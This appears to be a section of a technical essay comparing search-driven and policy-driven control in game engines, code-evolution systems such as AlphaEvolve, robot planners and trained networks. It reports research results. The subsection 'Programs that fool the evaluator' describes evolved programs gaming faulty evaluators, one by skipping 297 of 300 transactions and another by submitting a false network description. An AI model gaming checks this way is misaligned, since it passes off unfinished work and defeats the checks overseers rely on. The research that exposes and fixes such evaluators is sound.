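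If future experiments showed that people have a non-optimising outer layer, that would refute the claim that every generally capable agent needs a global optimiser at the top, but it wouldn't show that the human design is the best one. Evolution selected for leaving descendants in past environments, which differs from achieving the agent's own goals. It could also only modify existing brains, so it may never have produced an optimiser good enough to compete with habit. Looking only five moves ahead may be sensible for a brain with slow cells and a small energy supply, but a computer that can examine millions of positions a second has less reason to stop there.

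## Outer search and outer policies in game programs and AI agents

One can usually find out what starts, stops and overrules the search in a program by reading the code. The code is less helpful when a search has formed inside a trained network, so researchers have to experiment on the network by testing its behaviour or by changing its internal numbers and observing the effects.

### Tree search with a trained network

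AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself. For any position, its network returns a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value estimate, which predicts how likely the current player is to win (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

To choose a move, the program grows a tree of possible continuations by repeating three steps:

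1. It starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest total Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it runs the network once to get a policy and a value for it.
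3. It goes back up the tree and includes the new value in the average for every move along the way.

Suppose move A has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 60% and 11 tries, while move B has an average value of 0.48, a probability of 20% and one try. If the bonus is exactly P / (1 + N), A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.58, so the search tries B next. When time runs out, the program picks its move based on how often the search tried each one.

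The policy steers the search away from hopeless moves, and the value estimate removes the need to play every line to the end. In training, the program repeated the three steps 1,600 times per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The network then learned to predict both the search's choices and the winner, so each round of searching used a better network than the round before.

AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Its network alone, playing its most probable move without search, reached 3,055. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. If the scale holds across a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Even so, its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

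As in a typical chess program, the outer layer is a loop that lets the search make every decision that matters. In training games the loop could resign, but only when the search's estimate fell below a threshold. The search can control this much because the rules of Go exactly model everything that affects the result.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without searching a tree of moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they trained networks to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, would score each move. The program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. This is still a search one move deep, though researchers call the program searchless because it never examines the opponent's replies. A program that simply plays the move its policy gives the highest probability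 does no search.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran two older programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, in all three ways. These are the ratings from their tournament:

| Program | Policy only | Comparing legal moves | Tree search, 400 rounds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Their largest network scored 2,299, while Stockfish scored 2,935 with 1.5 seconds per move. Leela's policy alone did better than AlphaZero did when it looked only one move ahead, so a good enough policy can make up for a small search. But each program gained several hundred points from a larger search.

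The largest network also reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label, noting that ratings in online pools run well above those for ordinary tournament play and that nobody has tested these networks in long games.

Playing without search takes little computation per move, but training the network to do it takes a lot. Scoring the training moves took about 8,864 days of Stockfish's time, enough for Stockfish to play some 500 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, so the network has to play a great many moves before it saves computation overall.

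Policies have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a network designed to suit the geometry of the chessboard. Playing the move its policy ranked first, the network reached a rating of 2,374, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. Comparing the legal moves raised its rating to 2,466 but took about 20 times as much computation.

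Search remained useful even so. When Monroe and colleagues put the new network inside Leela's tree search, the engine was over 100 points stronger than a version with an older network, and versions of Leela with networks of this type beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Both engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists their April 2026 ratings as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela.

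Adding more search improves a chess program by smaller and smaller amounts. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. Another program, ChessLFM, gains about 310 points from search but takes 30 times as long per move. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that three networks without search scored between 48% and 60% against ChessLFM. Designers can therefore strengthen a chess program with either training or search, and the best programs use a lot of both.

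Chess and Go suit search unusually well because the program knows the rules exactly, a typical chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, and the result of a finished game is unambiguous. These ratings are strong evidence that search helps with a clearly defined problem, but they provide little evidence about what should define the problem.

### Search outside and inside a language model

A language model can take part in a search in two ways. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built both from a single model they had trained on game records written as text.

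In external search, an ordinary program runs the tree search and calls the model to list the legal moves, estimate their values and predict the board after each one. If the model returns text that the program can't interpret, the program gives that branch a score of minus infinity and never visits it again. The program therefore has some control of its own, although it checks only the format of an answer, not whether the move is good.

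External search raised the model's chess rating from 2,923 to 2,988 with 100 rounds and to 3,209 with 2,000. Schultz and colleagues warn that the higher figures are approximate because the researchers set the scale using ratings from fast games, which the model would be too slow to play when using search.

In internal search, the model itself writes out the search tree in a single response. Schultz and colleagues trained the model on search trees in text form, with instructions specifying how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. In one position, the model initially rated a losing move highest. It then wrote out the replies to its three highest-rated moves and switched to the only one that won. Its rating rose when it was instructed to write larger trees. It produced a tree of the right shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions.

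Internal search removes the outside program, but the search still doesn't have top-level control. The instructions set the size of the tree, and the model has learned to follow them. If the same model also decided when a position needed a larger tree, it would be a policy that calls a search, with both inside one network.

### A model in a loop, and a loop around a model

The same choice comes up when a language model has to do a long task, such as writing software. The two basic designs look like this:

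```
MODEL IN CHARGE
repeat:
    action = model(task, everything so far)
    if action is "finish":
        stop
    result = carry_out(action)     (the action may be a search)
    add action and result to everything so far

SEARCH IN CHARGE
archive = a starting program
repeat until the budget runs out:
    examples  = select(archive)
    candidate = model(task, examples)
    score     = evaluator(candidate)
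    add candidate to archive if it scores well enough
return the best program in archive
```

In the first design, the model picks each next action from what has happened so far. A language model running the delivery robot's day might read the list of errands, call the route-finder, find that the route goes through a corridor the cleaners have just washed, and request another. The model starts the search, sets its problem and can ignore the result. The loop around the model does little more than carry out actions and, in most systems, stop the model when it reaches its usage limit. This agent has a non-optimising outer layer unless the model itself compares whole plans before every action.

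AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, follows the second design. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then takes programs from its database, has language models modify them, runs and scores the results, and keeps the best of the programs that work. To avoid accumulating many copies of one idea, it can also keep the best program of each kind or evolve several populations separately.

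Software for machine-learning research often works in a similar way. AIDE, a 2025 program for machine-learning competitions, arranges its attempts in a tree. A fixed rule determines whether it starts a new attempt, repairs a broken one or improves the best one so far, and a language model writes the code.

Searches of this kind can also contain other searches. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly produced programs that themselves searched for solutions to a mathematical problem. It scored each program by what the program found in a fixed time. This saves money, because one expensive call to a language model can produce a cheap program that checks a huge number of possibilities.

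AlphaEvolve resembles Nesov's recipe for a wrapper-mind, since a loop with a fixed goal prompts a model for suggestions and keeps whatever scores highest. But for the people who use it, AlphaEvolve is a bounded search, because its options are all programs for one problem and its evaluator measures only those programs. The search doesn't cover whether to use another team's computers or whether the problem is worth solving.

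*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. They often understood what they wanted only after seeing results they didn't want. So although a search runs for hours without supervision, people, rather than another AlphaEvolve search, keep changing the problem it works on.

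### Comparisons at equal cost

These outer searches have produced impressive results, but it is easy to credit the search method for gains that came from spending more on computing. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary searches like AlphaEvolve's with best-of-*N* sampling, a much simpler method in which the model writes every program from the task description alone.

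Researchers usually let both methods generate the same number of programs. But an evolutionary search makes longer requests because each one includes earlier programs. Oved and colleagues found that each program from the evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, while each independently generated program used 4,000 to 6,000. Generating programs independently therefore allows nearly six times as many attempts for the same money.

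They replayed 600 runs on five tasks and compared the best scores. The ranges below cover the three evolutionary methods:

| Task | Advantage of evolution with equal programs | Advantage with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle is as large as possible | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
| Planning data broadcasts | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
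| Scheduling transactions | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| Scheduling requests to language models | under 1% | under 1% |

Starting from earlier attempts helps on the triangle problem because progress there comes from a long series of small improvements to a good solution. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good and used far fewer resources. The comparison somewhat favours independent sampling, because it had nearly stopped improving on most tasks by the end, while the evolutionary searches were still improving.

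*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reached a similar conclusion across four kinds of task, including machine-learning competitions with a time limit. In every case, either independent sampling or a simple method that builds on earlier attempts did at least as well as a purpose-built system. But evolution sometimes helps. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs for managing mobile networks, found that evolutionary searches kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. The experiment matched the methods only by number of proposals, so longer requests may explain some of the difference.

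The best search method can also depend on the size of the budget and how it is divided. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a task on which the method that looked worst in a single run came out best when they ran it 40 times and kept the top result. A designer who chooses the outer search after a small trial may therefore choose the wrong one for the real job.

Independent sampling is also a form of search, so none of this evidence favours an outer layer without search. The comparisons show that on many tasks most of the benefit comes from a good model and a reliable way to recognise a good answer, and an elaborate method for choosing what to try next adds little.

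### Programs that fool the evaluator

In the transaction task, a program has to schedule 300 transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. One evolutionary search found a program that scored five times as high as the simple method's best, but that program scheduled only three transactions, and the evaluator didn't check for the missing 297. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the search's advantage fell from 406% to 2%.

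This is the danger of picking the best of many candidates with a faulty evaluator, and evolution makes it worse by building on whatever scores well. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used versions of the same trick.

A subtler trick appeared in the broadcast task. The evaluator calculated the price of a plan from a description of the network that the program itself had submitted. A program could submit a false description in which all the data was delivered, pass the checks, and be assigned a fraction of the true price. Running the program again produced the same false price, so an outer layer that only repeated the evaluation would have accepted it. Oved and colleagues caught the trick only by comparing the program's description with the real network.

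Such mistakes matter less when the evaluator can check the whole answer. In the circle and triangle problems, the evaluators checked the arrangement of circles or points, and Oved and colleagues found no successful tricks. A program can often verify a mathematical construction exactly, which it can't do for most plans for a working day. This may be part of why AlphaEvolve has done so well in mathematics.

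### Letting the model run the search

A fixed outer search uses the same method whatever it finds. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes what language models know about searching. It cites a comparison of 30 fixed methods given equal budgets, none of which was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems.

In their system, a language model with programming tools runs the search itself. It can look up any earlier attempt in a database, test ideas, write new tools, and submit candidates for scoring. The database makes it easy to use a standard search method for a while, then drop it. When the model is stuck, or when rereading its notes becomes too expensive, it records what it has learned and ends the session. A new session starts with the same database but none of the old reasoning, which makes it easier to try a different idea.

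The designs divide control of the search differently:

| Design | What starts the search | What stops it | What can reject its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with a search tool | The model | The tool's limit | The model |
| AlphaEvolve | The people who set the problem | The budget they set | The same people |
| AgentDiscover | The model, within each session | The model or the budget | A scoring server that the model can't alter |

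AgentDiscover would have placed first against the human competitors in seven past programming contests. On 11 tasks in mathematics and computer systems, it matched or beat every earlier system that used the same language model, and it generally reached good results at lower cost. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found that the evaluators in several earlier studies could be cheated, and fixed those evaluators.

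These results are evidence against the view that the strongest system needs a fixed outer search, at least for problems of this kind. However, they don't isolate the effect of letting the model direct the search, because AgentDiscover also gives it experiments, reusable tools and a better memory, any of which might account for part of the gain. The model can abandon any search method, but it can't change the score that the server gives a candidate.

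### Planning time on a robot

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) includes a world model that predicts how a scene will change when a robot arm moves. The robot receives a picture of the desired result. To choose a movement, it generates many candidates, predicts the result of each, scores them by how closely the predicted results match the picture, and generates new candidates similar to the best ones.

Planning this way takes about 16 seconds per action. With Cosmos, a larger world model from NVIDIA that predicts video frames, the same kind of planning took about four minutes. Both are too slow to safely control a wheel that has started to slip.

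Faster computers will shorten these times, and the robot could plan in larger steps. But the search in V-JEPA 2 also controlled only part of the task. To have the arm pick something up and put it elsewhere, the researchers supplied a series of pictures, and the program moved from one to the next on a fixed schedule. The search only worked out how to reach the state shown in each picture.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

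In all of these programs, a person can point to the search in the code or in the text that a model writes. Training can also produce something like a search inside a network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in world model or planner. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

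They first looked for plans by training a simple classifier to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, using the network's activity. A similar classifier predicted the player's own movements. Both classifiers did far better with the network's activity than with the picture of the board alone. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

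Bush and colleagues then watched how these routes developed. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which saves work by starting at both ends and meeting in the middle. In some cases, the network began with an obvious route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps before moving, the network's plans became more accurate.

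Finally, they changed the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long path, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the player took the long path and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases. Random changes of the same size worked about 30% of the time. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases. The plans therefore affect what the player does.

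This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce planning, even if nobody asks for it. It is less certain that the network compares plans, because Bush and colleagues support that claim mainly with examples. The network also has no separate part that decides when to plan. Its designers gave it three rounds of computation per move, and it plans during all of them.

The Sokoban player may come quite close to a global optimiser, since its plan covers the whole board and its only goal is to solve the puzzle. But the board has only 64 squares, and an agent with many different tasks might learn the same kind of planner and use it only for some of them. This experiment can't show whether that would happen.

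In a chess network, the part that finds a good plan may not control which move is played. Miłosz and colleagues discuss earlier work in which a network from the Leela project often found the winning move in its middle layers, then replaced it with a safer one in the last layer. In the network they studied themselves, the right move was the second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Further training on complete games raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% without making it a weaker player. Training on puzzles alone improved its puzzle-solving more but lowered its rating by about 260 points, so the late shift to safer moves may often be useful.

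### What a capable policy reveals about the world

Bush and colleagues needed access to the network's internal activity, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that for some agents, behaviour alone is enough to reveal a world model.

The theorem concerns agents that accept goals as instructions. A goal can have several steps, such as "go to the post room, then the lift, then the storage room", and offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, for every goal of up to *n* steps. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that the environment's rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

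Suppose an action leads to a certain result with probability P. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the lift works 80% of the time and the robot succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible robot. The estimate is then within 20 percentage points of the truth if the robot can manage goals with 11 steps, and within two points if it can manage goals with 1,001 steps.

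The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose the robot must try the lift 100 times and can choose between two ways to succeed. It can go left first and succeed if the lift works more than 70 times, or go right first and succeed if the lift works 70 times or fewer. A robot that is good at reaching goals will go left. If the number 70 is gradually raised, the robot will at some point start going right, and the number at which it switches shows roughly how reliable the lift is, without the robot having to describe the lift or show anyone its code.

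An agent that cares only about its next step doesn't need this knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always makes the best choice. When they tested the method on agents that failed completely at some goals, the estimates were still good on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

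The theorem weakens the case for very simple reactive robots. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot could do without an internal one. That can work for a robot that wanders and avoids walls, but a robot that can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps must carry a lot of information about its environment.

Such a robot need not have an optimiser on top. The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model but, as Richens and colleagues note, not whether the agent uses that information to plan. A robot that looks up every action in a table could pass all the tests, and its choices would reveal the lift's reliability just as well.

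A table for goals of 1,000 steps would be far too large to build, so a real agent would probably have to calculate some of its answers, perhaps by searching. But the goals still come from outside the policy. The robot could follow a rule to deliver parcels until four o'clock and then tidy the meeting room, and its policy could use an excellent world model for each task. The theorem applies equally to this robot and to one that searches for the best way to spend its whole day.

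### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a maze and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. It did well in small, open mazes and made more mistakes in large or crowded ones. Rotating or reflecting the maze didn't significantly change its performance, so the model wasn't just relying on a bias towards one direction.

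The model could also handle a goal with several steps. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a different maze, where two routes were equally short, it usually took the one with a useless key on it.

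A search for the shortest route wouldn't detour for a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always suppress this association. If so, the model is a little like a person whose habits interfere with a plan. But a planner whose goal gave some weight to collecting keys could make the same detours, so behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

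The researchers found a rough map inside the model. A trained classifier could identify about 70% to 75% of the squares from the model's activity before the model began to reason, and it usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Averaged over mazes of different sizes, about 58% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if this rough map had been correct. Some of the model's failures therefore seem to come from a poor world model rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

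They found less evidence of a long plan. A classifier could predict the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before. The best classifier predicted the next five moves correctly in only 7% of cases, although guessing would succeed about once in a thousand. Reasoning seems to have made the next move easier to predict but later moves harder.

The biggest difference from the Sokoban player appeared when Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves. Altering one layer at a time, at the points where they had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The model may use its map and plan in a way that these changes didn't reach, or something else in the network may choose the moves.
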